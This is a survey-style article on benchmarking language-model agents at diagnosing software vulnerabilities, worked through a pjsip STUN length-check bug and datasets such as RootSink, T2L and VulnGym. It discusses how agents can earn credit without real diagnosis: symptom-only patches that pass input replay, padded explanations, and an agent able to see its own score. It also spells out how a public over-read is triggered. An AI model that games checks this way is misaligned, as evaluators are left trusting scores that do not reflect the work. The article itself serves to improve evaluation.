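# Evaluating language-model agents on root-cause analysis of software security vulnerabilities

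## Root causes, crash sites and the parts of an evaluation

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an outsider can use against a program or the people who run it, for example to read private data. Root-cause analysis of a vulnerability means finding the mistake in the code that makes a crash or an attack possible, and explaining how the mistake leads to the failure. Security engineers have mostly done this analysis by hand, reading backwards through the code from a failure. Researchers now give the same task to agents, which are language models running in a loop with tools for reading, searching, editing and running code. They have also built tests to measure how well agents do it.

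Root-cause analysis attracts interest partly because there are so many crashes to explain. A fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to software to find those that make it fail, produces failures much faster than people can examine them. *RCABench* (Nishimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which a fuzzer generated more than 254,000 crashing inputs for 39 distinct bugs. Someone then has to work out which crashes come from the same bug and what is wrong with the code in each case.

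### Memory errors and sanitizer reports

Many of the bugs in these tests come from C and C++ programs. A C program can reserve a block of memory of a set size, called a buffer, but the language doesn't prevent later instructions from reading or writing past its end. Such an access is a memory-safety error. Other memory-safety errors include use after free, where the program keeps using memory it has already released, and reading memory before the program has stored anything in it. A stray write can corrupt data the program relies on, and a stray read can leak the contents of nearby memory, but an ordinary build often keeps running with no visible sign of the error.

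For that reason, developers test with sanitizers, which are checks the compiler inserts to report memory errors and other faults while the program runs. AddressSanitizer catches accesses outside a buffer and uses of freed memory, and MemorySanitizer catches uses of uninitialised values. A sanitizer report gives the type of error, the crash site and the crash stack. The crash site, which some papers call the sink, is the place where the sanitizer detected the failure. The crash stack is the chain of function calls active when the program crashed. An input that triggers the vulnerability is called a proof-of-concept input, whether a fuzzer or a person made it.

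### A length check in pjsip

*RootSink* (Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a bug in pjsip, a C library for internet calls, to introduce its dataset of C and C++ crashes. The library decodes STUN messages, which devices use to find out what address they have on the far side of a router. Each attribute in a STUN message starts with a 4-byte header that declares the length of the value that follows. The sender chooses that length, so the decoder checks it against the number of bytes left in the message. The check is wrong because the bytes left include the attribute's own header, which the programmer did not allow for.

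Suppose that 12 bytes are left in the buffer, 4 of header and 8 of value, and that an attacker's message declares a value of 12 bytes. The program checks that the number of bytes left is not less than the declared length. Both are 12, so it accepts the attribute. Three function calls deeper, `pj_memcpy` copies 12 bytes starting after the header, where only 8 are left. It reads the last 4 from beyond the buffer, and that read is the crash site. The root cause is the earlier check, which doesn't account for the 4 bytes of header.

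The bug appears to be CVE-2022-23537 (a CVE number identifies a publicly known vulnerability). Fontaine (2023), in *package/libpjsip*, reproduces the developer patch, the code change the project's maintainers made to fix it. Like the fix in RootSink, the patch consists of eight hunks, or blocks of changed lines. One hunk changes the condition for rejecting an attribute from `pdu_len < attr_val_len` to `pdu_len < attr_val_len + ATTR_HDR_LEN`. With the header counted, 12 is less than 16 and the decoder rejects the message. When Sijwali and colleagues applied only that hunk, the crash stopped.

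The sanitizer report shows that the program read past a buffer inside `pj_memcpy`. The decoder is also on the crash stack, three calls up, but its entry points to the line where it called the next function. The faulty comparison is on another line and had no memory error of its own, so the sanitizer could not detect it. This pattern is common. Sijwali and colleagues compared crash reports with 1,273 places in the code where a single hunk of a developer patch had stopped a crash. The reports included the right function for 843 of those places and the right line for only 81.

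Sometimes the function at fault is missing from the stack trace as well. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language, where the compiler packs a function's arguments wrongly and the virtual machine that later runs the compiled program reads out of bounds. The compiler has finished by the time of the crash, so the stack contains only the virtual machine's functions. A crash found by fuzzing may even have its cause outside the software under test. *FuzzAgent* (2026) points out that a call trace locates the failure but does not establish whether the small program that the fuzzer uses to call a library called it correctly.

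Suppose a programmer or an agent adds a bounds check to the copy in pjsip so that it cannot read past the end of the message. The proof-of-concept input no longer crashes the program, so a test that only replays this input passes. But the decoder still accepts attributes that run up to four bytes past the end of the message, and any other code that relies on the accepted length can make the same out-of-bounds read.

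The public notices of the vulnerability, called advisories, are even less informative. OSV's *PJSIP vulnerable to heap buffer overflow when decoding STUN message* (2022), the entry for this CVE in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, mentions a possible over-read when the library parses a crafted message with an unknown attribute, but it does not mention the length check. It labels the vulnerability CWE-122, a heap-based buffer overflow, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of types of software weakness. The project's own advisory, in the copy published as CERT-Renater's *Heap buffer overflow when decoding STUN message* (2022), lists no CWE. Under the labelling rule in RootSink, an out-of-bounds read that AddressSanitizer reports is CWE-125. CWE-122 and CWE-125 both describe the bad access, while a label for the mistake itself would be something like CWE-1284,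 improper validation of a quantity.

### Diagnosis and the tasks around it

Security benchmarks test several skills that are easily confused. Root-cause analysis, or diagnosis, starts from a known failure, whereas in detection the agent must decide whether code is vulnerable without being given a failure to explain. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) also separates detection from localisation, because judging a preselected function is a different problem from finding it in a whole repository. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent tested on preselected functions may label the code correctly while pointing to the wrong defect, and that such a test cannot expose the error.

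Reproducing a known vulnerability means writing an input that triggers it. This can take a good deal of insight or none. The pjsip advisory, for example, credits the discovery to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, and a fuzzer works without understanding what a length field is for. A crash may also come from a different bug. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, requires agents to produce crashing inputs, and *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a review of whether such an input reaches the intended defect. A language model does the review by tracing where the bad state arises and looking for a shared origin, such as the same missing check. Crashing at the same site is not enough for two inputs to pass.

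Exploitation starts from the crash and works toward an effect that an attacker wants. The pjsip bug offers an attacker little, because the over-read is at most four bytes long. The OSV record rates its impact as high on availability, low on confidentiality and none on integrity. An attacker needs to know what the bad access can reach and how to control it, but often doesn't need to know why the check was wrong. Patching changes the code, and it can be done without a diagnosis, as with the guard at the copy. An engineer can also diagnose the bug without patching it, for example by explaining the missing four bytes in an email to the maintainers.

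Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*, treat exploitation, root-cause analysis, patching and the validation of a fix as separate functions, and they grade diagnosis on five levels. The levels fit pjsip quite well:

1. The agent describes the symptom, which is about as far as the advisory goes.
2. It narrows the fault to a component, the STUN decoder.
3. It identifies the exact line, the comparison that omits the header.
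4. It traces the causal chain from the declared length through the faulty check to the copy.
5. It recognises the broader pattern, for instance that other length checks in the library might omit a header too.

Most benchmarks test somewhere between the second and fourth levels, so it helps to know which level an agent must reach to earn a given score.

Operators of online services also use the term "root-cause analysis" for tracing an outage back through logs to a faulty component or piece of code. *CLEW* (2026), which works backwards from log messages, is research of this kind, as are the systems for microservices that Khurana and Jain mention. That task relies on different evidence and usually has no crashing input to replay, so its results are weak evidence about the diagnosis of vulnerabilities.

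### From the material to the grade

An evaluation gives an agent some material, a set of tools, a budget and a fixed form for its answer. A grader then scores the answer, in most designs against a reference answer, which is the location, explanation or patch that the evaluators consider correct. Four existing tests show how much each of these parts can vary.

| Test | Material | Tools and budget | Answer | Reference and grading |
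|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench, as run by Shen and colleagues | Vulnerable code, sanitizer report, proof-of-concept input, validation commands | Editing, compiling and testing; up to $5 per task | Patch | Replay of the input |
| RootSink's localisation task (Sijwali and colleagues) | Vulnerable build, crashing input, crash report, position and CWE of the crash site | None prescribed | Location | Place where one hunk stopped the crash; same file or function |
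| VulnGym's end-to-end task (Ji and colleagues) | Repository, title and description from the advisory | Read-only commands | Entry point, critical operation and the path between them | Human-checked annotations; match within five lines |
| VLoc Bench (Priyanshu and colleagues) | Repository, general description of a CWE | Read-only terminal; 15 commands, 20 turns | List of files | Source files that the developer patch changed; overlap of the two lists |

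The agent's task depends on the material it is given. With the crash report for pjsip, it has a handful of functions to read, and the mistake is in one of them. With the advisory text, it has to find the code that decodes STUN messages. With only the description of CWE-122, it has to search a whole library for any heap overflow, with no specific failure to explain. That last task is closer to detection, so a low score on it is weak evidence that an agent cannot diagnose a crash.

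A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If the material is too long, a test may cut off the excess, which is called truncation, and the missing part may contain the root cause. A model may also have information that nobody meant to give it. The pjsip fix has been public since December 2022, so a model may have seen it in training and may reproduce it instead of working it out. Researchers call this memorisation.

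An agent's tools also affect the task. An agent that can compile and run pjsip can print the two numbers just before the comparison and see that they are equal, while one with a read-only terminal has to infer this from the source. A limited budget can cause a slow diagnosis to be scored as a wrong one. In VLoc Bench, an agent that uses up its budget on a vulnerable repository without submitting any files gets no credit, however close it was to the answer.

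How much understanding a correct answer shows depends on its form, and a file name shows the least. The file with the faulty check is `stun_msg.c`, which an agent could guess from the words "STUN message" in the advisory and a directory listing. The exact line is better evidence, because the agent has to go up the stack from the crash site to find it. But length checks are obvious places to look, and the agent may not know what is wrong with this one. In VulnGym, the agent must give the path from an externally reachable entry point to the critical operation, which tests part of the causal chain. Some older tools for root-cause analysis add a condition to the line. In Nishimura and colleagues' example from the image library LibTIFF, the location is an `if` statement and the condition is that the variable `count` equals four. Such a condition is close to an explanation, and one can check it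 by running the program.

A correct CWE label is by itself weak evidence that an agent has found the root cause. Sijwali and colleagues matched the dataset's label for 58% of their test records without looking at any code, by guessing the most frequent root-cause CWE for each type of crash.

Only a written explanation can state directly why the code is wrong and how that causes the failure, but it is also the easiest answer to pad. An agent can confidently restate the sanitizer report, and a hurried reader may mistake this for a diagnosis. Evaluators can compile and test a patch, but it doesn't state why the code was wrong, and the agent may have found it by trying changes until the crash went away. A patch that corrects the comparison in pjsip is good evidence that the agent located the mistake, provided the agent had not seen the fix before.

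The grading method depends on the form of the answer. A short program can compare file names and line numbers, and a test machine can rebuild the software with a patch and replay the input. Explanations must be graded by a human expert or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answer. Comparing an answer with a reference is valid only if the reference is right. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which evaluators must find the root cause themselves before they can judge whether a patch repairs it. Most evaluators take the root cause from the developer patch, but developers also sometimes fix only the symptom.

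## How the correct root cause is established

Programmers can often fix a bug in more than one place, so an evaluator who names a single correct root cause is often choosing among several candidates. Nishimura and colleagues describe a typical case in which function A produces data that follow one rule, and function B, which processes the data, expects another. A programmer can change A to follow B's rule or change B to accept A's. If the root cause is the place that should be fixed, A and B are both defensible answers.

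Even a small fix can often go in more than one place. In CVE-2017-15232, the image library Libjpeg crashed because it used a null pointer, an address that points to no data, without checking it first. One developer patch adds the check just before a loop, and another adds it at the top of the loop's body. Nishimura and colleagues think this can happen often when the mistake is missing code. Missing code has no line number, so the evaluator has to decide where it should have been.

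### Statistical tools and their reference answers

Nishimura and colleagues ran into this problem while comparing statistical tools for root-cause analysis. One of them, AURORA (2020), starts from a single crashing input. A fuzzer randomly changes this input to produce many similar ones, some of which crash the program and some of which don't. AURORA runs the program on all of them and records which instructions execute and what values the variables take. It then looks for conditions that separate the crashing runs from the others, such as `count == 4` in the LibTIFF example, and ranks the corresponding places in the code by confidence. VulnLoc (2021) works in the same way, but its fuzzer concentrates on inputs whose execution path stays close to that of the original crash.

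The score for a tool that ranks possible root-cause locations is the position of the reference location in its list. After four hours of fuzzing, VulnLoc ranked the reference location for the null pointer bug in Libjpeg first, and AURORA ranked it sixth. For a bug in readelf, a program that displays the contents of executable files, AURORA ranked it first and VulnLoc fourth. No tool did best on all seven bugs in the comparison.

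A rank means little without knowing which lines counted as correct. Earlier studies of these tools did not fully disclose their reference answers. Nishimura and colleagues accepted several reasonable locations for each bug and published them with short explanations. They regard this as a temporary measure, because a tool can still lose credit for a valid location missing from the list.

### Labels taken from developer patches

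Large datasets take their reference labels from developer patches. The builders find a commit (a recorded set of code changes) that fixed a known vulnerability and label the earlier version of every function it changed as vulnerable. BigVul and CVEfixes, two widely used collections, are built this way. The method works well when the commit only fixes the vulnerability, but developers also rename things, tidy up and adjust neighbouring functions while they fix a bug, so functions that were never vulnerable can be labelled as such.

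*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from zstd, a compression library. The fix for CVE-2019-11922 changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. Only one hunk changes the program's runtime behavior, while the others add debugging messages. Zhang and Chen's agent built an input that made the old version write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer in `ZSTD_buildCTable`. The fixed version returned an error instead. The agent could not trigger a fault in the other three functions. If an evaluator used all four as the reference, an agent that correctly named only `ZSTD_buildCTable` would seem to have missed three of the four functions.

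Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, measured how often functions are wrongly labeled vulnerable. They randomly sampled 50 functions labeled vulnerable from the combined BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul datasets, and read the code, the commit, the CVE description and the developers' discussions. The labels were correct for 25% of the functions from BigVul and 51.7% of those from CVEfixes. Half of the BigVul functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. In others, the developer had changed the function only to keep it consistent with the fix, or the vulnerability was spread over several functions.

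Later papers often repeat the figures of 25% correct labels for BigVul and 51.7% for CVEfixes, but both come from small samples of functions. The percentages are consistent with 8 correct labels out of 32 for BigVul and 15 out of 29 for CVEfixes, with some functions belonging to more than one dataset. At those sample sizes, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 13% to 42% for BigVul and 34% to 69% for CVEfixes.

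An audit's result also depends on what the auditor accepts as a correct label. Chen and colleagues rejected a label if the vulnerability could not be recognised from the labelled function alone, and they did not count the caller of a vulnerable function as vulnerable. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), Croft, Babar and Kholoosi asked only whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported vulnerability, and they provisionally accepted ambiguous cases. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), Ding, Fu and colleagues applied Chen and colleagues' stricter method to Devign, a dataset whose builders had checked the commits by hand. Zhang and Chen also report figures from an audit by Risse and colleagues.

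| Audit | Correct labels, BigVul | Correct labels, Devign | What the auditors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25% | Not measured | The function itself contains the vulnerability |
| Ding and colleagues | Not measured | 24% | The same, by majority vote of three people |
| Risse and colleagues | 39% | 47% | The function is vulnerable |
| Croft and colleagues | 54.3% | 80% | The change is relevant to the reported vulnerability |

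Part of the spread comes from differences between samples, but auditors also disagree about the same code. Croft and colleagues and Risse and colleagues both audited 70 of the same BigVul functions and agreed on 77.1% of them. Given how often each group accepted a label, they would have agreed on 48.9% by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (77.1 − 48.9) / (100 − 48.9), or 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

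Running the code settles some of these disputes. Zhang and Chen had their agent try to trigger a fault in each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. It confirmed 57.2% of the labels and rejected 19.0%. Most of the rest remained undecided, because failing to trigger a bug doesn't prove there is none. Two reviewers checked a sample without knowing the agent's decisions, and their judgments matched at least 90% of the sampled decisions of each kind in every dataset.

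A confirmed label can still be a wrong reference for root-cause analysis, because Zhang and Chen accept any real defect in the function, even if it isn't the one the CVE describes. For seven BigVul functions that Zhang and Chen's agent confirmed, Risse and colleagues had located the reported defect in another function changed by the same commit. To grade an explanation of the CVE, an evaluator needs that other function.

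### Advisories and CWE labels

An advisory usually comes with a CWE label. MITRE asks for the label to identify the weakness that caused the vulnerability, but the people who write advisories often describe what an attacker can do with it. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) discusses CVE-2026-26014, which involves the encryption method AES-GCM. AES-GCM needs a fresh number, called a nonce, for every message encrypted under the same key. The affected software picked nonces at random, so two messages could receive the same one, and an attacker could then recover an authentication key and forge messages. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the main public source of CWE labels, lists the vulnerability under CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, but the mistake was reusing a nonce, which is CWE-323.

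Nong and colleagues built an agent that chooses a CWE category from the advisory, the patch and the code, and compared its choices with the NVD's labels for 15,556 vulnerabilities. They matched exactly in 49.70% of cases. In another 31.37%, the NVD's label was a defensible alternative, mostly because CWE categories overlap. The NVD's label contradicted the evidence in 3.63%, or 564 cases, and a manual review confirmed 434 of those as errors. In a separate test, the agent chose the expected label for 85 of 100 vulnerabilities, so some of the mismatches are probably the agent's mistakes.

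Clear errors therefore seem much rarer in CWE labels than in function labels. However, for nearly a third of these vulnerabilities, a grader that requires an exact match could reject an answer as good as the reference. Clear errors can also mislead diagnosis. For example, the zstd vulnerability is labeled as a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of parallel operations, but the fault that Zhang and Chen reproduced is a missing check on the size of the output buffer.

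### References made by hand

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) built *Magma*, a benchmark for fuzzers, by hand. They put 118 known bugs back into recent versions of seven programs and libraries. For each bug, they read the report and the fix, worked out which changes to reverse, and wrote a condition that is true when the bug is triggered. They inserted this condition as a check, called a canary, before the point where the program misbehaves. In one of their examples, the program divides by `a * b`, and the canary tests whether `a` or `b` is zero.

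A canary checks a condition on the program's values, so it can distinguish triggering a bug from merely reaching it, which a line number can't. For example, the faulty length check in pjsip runs on every attribute of an ordinary STUN message but does harm only when the declared length is slightly too large. However, a canary doesn't have to mark the original mistake. One placed just before the copy in pjsip could detect every bad read without identifying the length check as the cause.

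Hazimeh and colleagues also depended on developer patches, and had to separate changes that belonged to different bugs. Some fixes were spread over several commits, for instance because the first attempt missed some cases. For 34% of the bugs, the fix spanned more than one block, function or module. The researchers relied heavily on developers' comments in bug reports to work out what the code was supposed to do. They decided against automating the process because they expected the results to be incomplete and error-prone.

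Evaluators can also ask several experts and keep the answers they agree on. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, gave twelve professional software engineers 27 real bugs from widely used programs. According to *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), each engineer received a short bug report, the source code and a failing test, and had to point out the faulty statements, explain the error and write a patch. DBGBENCH, the dataset from this experiment, counts a location as important if at least half of the participants reported it independently. Most participants explained a given error similarly, which suggests that a written explanation may be a more consistent reference than a line number. But the engineers together spent a month on 27 bugs, so the method is slow for a benchmark with thousands.

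### Testing the fix one hunk at a time

The RootSink dataset replaces much of this manual work with experiments. Sijwali and colleagues took most of its crashes from ARVO, a collection of reproducible crashes found by OSS-Fuzz, and from syzbot, a service that fuzzes the Linux kernel. Program rules, with no person or model choosing individual labels, process each crash as follows:

1. Run the crashing input on the vulnerable version and check that a sanitizer reports a failure.
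2. Run the input twice on the fixed version and check that no sanitizer reports anything. The logs must show that the program processed the input, so that a run that silently failed does not count as a success.
3. Rebuild the vulnerable version with a single hunk of the developer patch and replay the input. Repeat this for the other hunks, starting with the smallest, until one of them stops the crash.
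4. Record the place that this hunk changes as a "tested repair site".
5. Read the check that the hunk adds and assign a CWE by rule. A test for a null pointer, for example, leads to CWE-476, null pointer dereference.

The latest release has 3,341 records from 354 projects. Sijwali and colleagues reproduced 1,954 of the crashes themselves, and a single hunk stopped the crash in 1,275 of those. They use the tested repair site as the root cause in 1,273 records.

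Testing whether a hunk stops the crash gives better evidence than checking whether it belongs to the commit. The test would discard zstd's debugging messages, for instance, because none of them would stop the crash. But it shows only that a hunk is sufficient to stop the crash for one input. In 749 records the patch has just one code hunk, so the test confirms that the patch works but doesn't help choose between locations. A hunk can also stop the crash by guarding against the symptom rather than fixing the cause. This is a real possibility for 234 of the 1,162 tested sites for which the function is known, because they lie within five lines of the crash.

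No single hunk passes the test if a fix needs two hunks together. For this or other reasons, 679 of the reproduced crashes have no successful hunk. For many of them, the dataset uses the sanitizer report instead. MemorySanitizer can report where a program allocated memory that it later read uninitialised, and AddressSanitizer can report where it freed memory that it later used. Sijwali and colleagues call such a place an origin site, and 434 records use one as the root. Another 70 have a location suggested by static analysis (analysis of the code without running it) or by the pattern of the fix, and 177 have no root location.

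### The blind audit of RootSink

Sijwali and colleagues then asked two graduate students to judge 150 records from an earlier version of the dataset, 130 of which were reproduced crashes. Both students were co-authors who had not helped build the dataset, and neither was a security specialist. The first had a year of research on generating secure code but little experience with sanitizers, and the second knew C and C++ systems but had no background in security. They saw the crash report, the developer patch and the recorded locations, but not the dataset's CWE labels or the method used to identify each location. They classified each location as the defect, a valid repair location, the crash site, unrelated or unclear.

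| Recorded root location | Sites judged | First rater: the defect | Second rater: the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested repair site | 53 | 68% | 92% |
| Origin site | 51 | 8% | 14% |
| Suggested site | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| All, weighted by their share of the dataset | 117 | 37% | 51% |

The weighted figures are so much lower because the audited version had almost as many origin sites (691) as tested repair sites (708). An origin site can be the place where a program frees memory, which is often correct code. The mistake is that another part of the program keeps using the memory afterwards. Sijwali and colleagues later replaced origin sites with tested repair sites wherever they had both. If the raters' verdicts on the old sample carried over to the latest release, the raters would accept roughly 51% and 70% of its located roots, but this is only a projection.

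The raters agreed on the root CWE in 83% of records (kappa 0.80) and on the location verdict in 75% (kappa 0.70). Agreement was fairly high on both, although the location agreement includes 17 records that both raters called unclear. Nobody settled the disagreements, so those records have no final verdict.

Each rater agreed with the dataset on the type of weakness (the root CWE) for 50 of the 51 origin sites, but rejected nearly all of the sites themselves. For the 53 repair sites tested, one rater matched the CWE in only 26 cases and the other in 32. An error in the reference could therefore give an agent full marks for the CWE and none for the location, or the reverse.

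Even the 68% and 92% may be too favourable, because the raters could see the developer patch, which contains every tested repair site. Sijwali and colleagues separately compared 22 tested sites with PatchBench's hand-curated patches for the same bugs. Eight sites were in or near a function that the curated patch edits, six were elsewhere in an edited file, and eight were in other files.

### What uncertain references do to a score

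Suppose an agent finds the true defect every time, and a benchmark checks its answers against the tested repair sites. The agent would score about 68% if the first rater is right and 92% if the second is. Running the agent more often will not reduce this uncertainty of 24 percentage points in the best possible score. The raters may have drawn the line between "the defect" and "a valid repair location" in different places, as two competent engineers could.

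Comparing only functions or files hides some errors in the reference, because a reference on the wrong line may still be in the right function. The raters' figures therefore don't translate directly into a ceiling for benchmarks scored this way.

Wrong references also shrink the measured differences between agents. Suppose 68% of the references are correct, and one agent finds 80% of the true defects while another finds 60%. They would score about 54% and 41%, assuming that neither matches a wrong reference by luck. Their order stays the same as long as the errors in the references are unrelated to how the agents work. But an agent that habitually adds a guard next to the crash would gain credit wherever the reference is such a guard, and could outscore an agent that diagnoses more accurately.

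A model trained on flawed labels can learn the flaws. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul, a model that detects vulnerable functions, on BigVul and tested it on functions whose labels they had checked by hand. Its precision, the share of flagged functions that were labeled vulnerable, fell by 50% when they replaced the original labels with the corrected ones. LineVul is not an agent and does not explain crashes, but training and testing a diagnosis model on the same kind of labels could inflate its score in the same way.

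## Scoring where the agent says the fault lies

The simplest way to grade a diagnosis is to compare the location the agent names with the one in the reference answer. This takes almost no effort, even for thousands of answers, and gives the same score every time. The location can be a file, a function or a line. In pjsip, these would be `stun_msg.c`, the decoder and the faulty comparison. An agent that names the wrong line may still name the right function and file, so a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluators state which of these they compared.

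### Hits, misses and false alarms

Some agents return a ranked list of suspected locations. Top-k accuracy is the share of tasks in which a correct location appears among the first k entries. Top-1 accuracy counts only the agent's first choice, while top-5 accuracy gives full credit for a correct location anywhere in the first five.

Other agents return a set of locations in no particular order, and a vulnerability may have several correct locations. Evaluators then use precision, the share of the named locations that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct locations that the agent named. Suppose an agent names three functions, and one of them is among the two correct ones. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2. The F1 score combines the two:

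F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

Under top-3 accuracy the same answer would count as a complete success, because one hit is enough.

F1 always lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent gains little by naming every file. If two files out of 1,000 are faulty, an agent that lists all 1,000 has perfect recall but a precision of 0.002, and its F1 is about 0.004. An ordinary average would be about 0.5.

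Evaluators often accept an answer within a few lines of the reference, because a statement can run over several lines and a missing check has no line at all. With a tolerance of five lines, any answer in an eleven-line window counts as correct, and in dense code that window can hold several unrelated statements.

### What the crash report already reveals

An agent that starts from a crash report should do better than copying an answer from it. Sijwali and colleagues measured how often copying could find the root function at the 208 tested repair sites in RootSink's test set, the places where one hunk of the developer patch had stopped the crash. The crashing function was also the root function at 37% of the sites, and the root function was somewhere on the crash stack at 67%.

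An agent that names one function should beat the 37% baseline, while one that lists many candidates, with no penalty for wrong ones, should beat the 67% baseline, because anyone can list the whole stack. F1 would penalize such a list. If every stack held ten functions and each crash had one root function, listing the stack would score an F1 of 0.18 when the root function was on it and 0.12 on average across all crashes, while naming only the crashing function would average 0.37.

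An agent could also get some lines right by copying the crash line. With a five-line tolerance, this would be correct for 234 of RootSink's 1,162 tested sites with a known function, or about 20%. Another 209 sites are elsewhere in the crashing function, and 306 are in one of its callers. The remaining 413, or 36%, are in functions that don't appear on the stack. An agent has to work out what happened earlier in the run to find those, so its score on them would be better evidence of diagnosis than its overall average.

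### From a crash to a line

*From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao et al., 2026) tests an agent called T2L on 50 crashes from the ARVO collection. T2L runs the vulnerable program on the crashing input and collects the sanitizer report, crash stack, debugger output and static analysis results. A language model reads this evidence and proposes ranges of suspicious lines. The budget is one dollar per crash.

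The agent receives two scores, both based on the developer patch. A program splits the source code into chunks along function boundaries. The detection score measures whether the agent flagged the chunks that the patch changed, and the localisation score is the share of the reference lines that the agent found. In the basic version, GPT-4.1 had the best detection score, 48.0%, and GPT-5 had the best localisation score, 41.7%. Xi and colleagues then made the agent follow several lines of reasoning from the same evidence and pool the candidates. This version produced the best results of the study. GPT-5 reached 58.0% on detection, and Qwen3 Next 80B, an open-weight model, rose from 5.9% to 54.8% on localisation.

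Both scores are forms of recall, so wrong candidates do not lower them. Pooling more candidates can raise the scores even if the agent is no better at telling the right line from the wrong ones, and this probably explains some of the ninefold increase for Qwen3 Next.

The ranges can also be wide. Xi and colleagues publish a run on a crash in OpenThread, a networking library, in which one candidate covered lines 170 to 180 of a file. The run scored 1.0 for both detection and localisation, but 0 on a stricter measure that requires a predicted range to have the same start and end as the reference range. The stricter measure is harsh, since a range that is one line too long fails. But although Xi and colleagues describe the localisation metric as exact line matching, a perfect score on it does not mean that the agent picked out the exact lines.

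A more serious problem is that the agent could see its own score. Its tools included the program that compares its candidates with the developer patch, and its instructions were to run the comparison, optionally propose new candidates, and compare again. Although the comparison returned scores and not the patch in the published run, the agent could use the scores to decide whether to keep guessing. An agent working on a new crash would not have these scores.

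T2L's 58.0% for detection is therefore hard to distinguish from the 67% scored by just listing the crash stack. The two figures also come from different samples, since Xi and colleagues aimed for ten crashes from each of five families, some of them rare, whereas most of RootSink's reproduced crashes are ones that OSS-Fuzz happened to find. Xi and colleagues compared T2L with adapted versions of two other agents, which did worse with most models, but they did not compare it with listing the crash stack.

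Without the component that collects crash evidence, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored zero. T2L did worst on system and runtime faults, such as failed internal checks, where no version found more than 29% of the lines. Many runs also reached the spending limit, including 81.6% of Claude 4 Sonnet's and 61.2% of GPT-5's. Qwen3 Next often failed earlier, producing no usable candidates in 44.9% of its runs.

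### VulnGym

Many vulnerabilities come with an advisory and no crash. In VulnGym's end-to-end task, Ji and colleagues give the agent an advisory's title and description and ask for three things:

- The entry point is a place that an outsider can reach and that can trigger the vulnerability, such as the function that handles a web request.
- The critical operation is the place where the vulnerability takes effect, for example an unsafe operation or a missing security check.
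- The trace is the ordered path through the code from the entry point to the critical operation.

Ji and colleagues give an example from Open WebUI, a web interface for language models. A user's saved prompt passes through several components before the program assigns it to `innerHTML`, which makes the browser treat it as part of the page. An attacker can hide a script in the prompt. The critical operation is the assignment, and the entry point would be the code that accepts the prompt.

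The critical operation isn't always the root cause. In pjsip, the copy that reads too far and the check that should have prevented it both fit the definition of a critical operation. An agent could therefore score well on critical operations by finding where the damage happens rather than the root cause.

VulnGym covers 184 advisories from 23 popular repositories. Ji and colleagues chose advisories published between November 2025 and April 2026, so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The benchmark has 408 entries, each with its own entry point, critical operation and trace, and one advisory can have several entries. Two reviewers checked every entry independently and agreed closely (kappa 0.87).

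An agent finds an entry if it names both the entry point and the critical operation in the right files, each within five lines. Entry recall is the share of entries found. Advisory recall is the share of advisories with at least one entry found. A third metric, edit similarity, counts the steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's trace into the reference trace, divides by the length of the longer trace, and subtracts the result from 1. If the reference has nine steps and the agent gives only six of them, in the right order, the similarity is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67.

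Ji and colleagues tested the larger models only on the hard cases, whose traces have at least nine steps. These comprise 31 advisories with 46 entries. They ran three models in each of three scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. The number of advisories found follows from the reported percentages:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | MiniSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 7 of 31 (22.6%) | 5 of 31 (16.1%) |
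| GLM-5.2 | 4 of 31 (12.9%) | 2 of 31 (6.5%) | 5 of 31 (16.1%) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4 of 31 (12.9%) | 5 of 31 (16.1%) | 5 of 31 (16.1%) |

The best agent found seven advisories and the worst found two. With 31 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 40% for the best and 2% to 21% for the worst, so the ranking is uncertain. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, found four advisories when run in Claude Code, as did GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3. Every cell of the table shows equal numbers of entries and advisories found, so no agent found a second route to the same vulnerability.

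Some of the low scores have little to do with diagnosis. GLM-5.2 in OpenHands failed 18 times because it returned no usable finding. Ji and colleagues sorted 347 failures across the nine agents. In 93, the agent named neither of the right files, and in 103 it got at least one file right but no line. In another 80, twice the number of entries the nine agents found in full, the agent located the critical operation and missed only the entry point. Those 80 answers get no credit in the end-to-end score, though someone interested in root causes would probably give them partial credit.

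Three further tasks give the agent part of the answer, to show which step is difficult. In the first, the agent receives the critical operation and looks for the entry points that lead to it. The best agent found 18.6% of them to within five lines. In the second, the agent receives the entry point and looks for the critical operations. The best agent found 30.2% of them, but precision was at most 5.2%. Some of the false alarms may be reasonable answers, because an entry point can lead to many sensitive operations and the reference lists only those tied to a known advisory.

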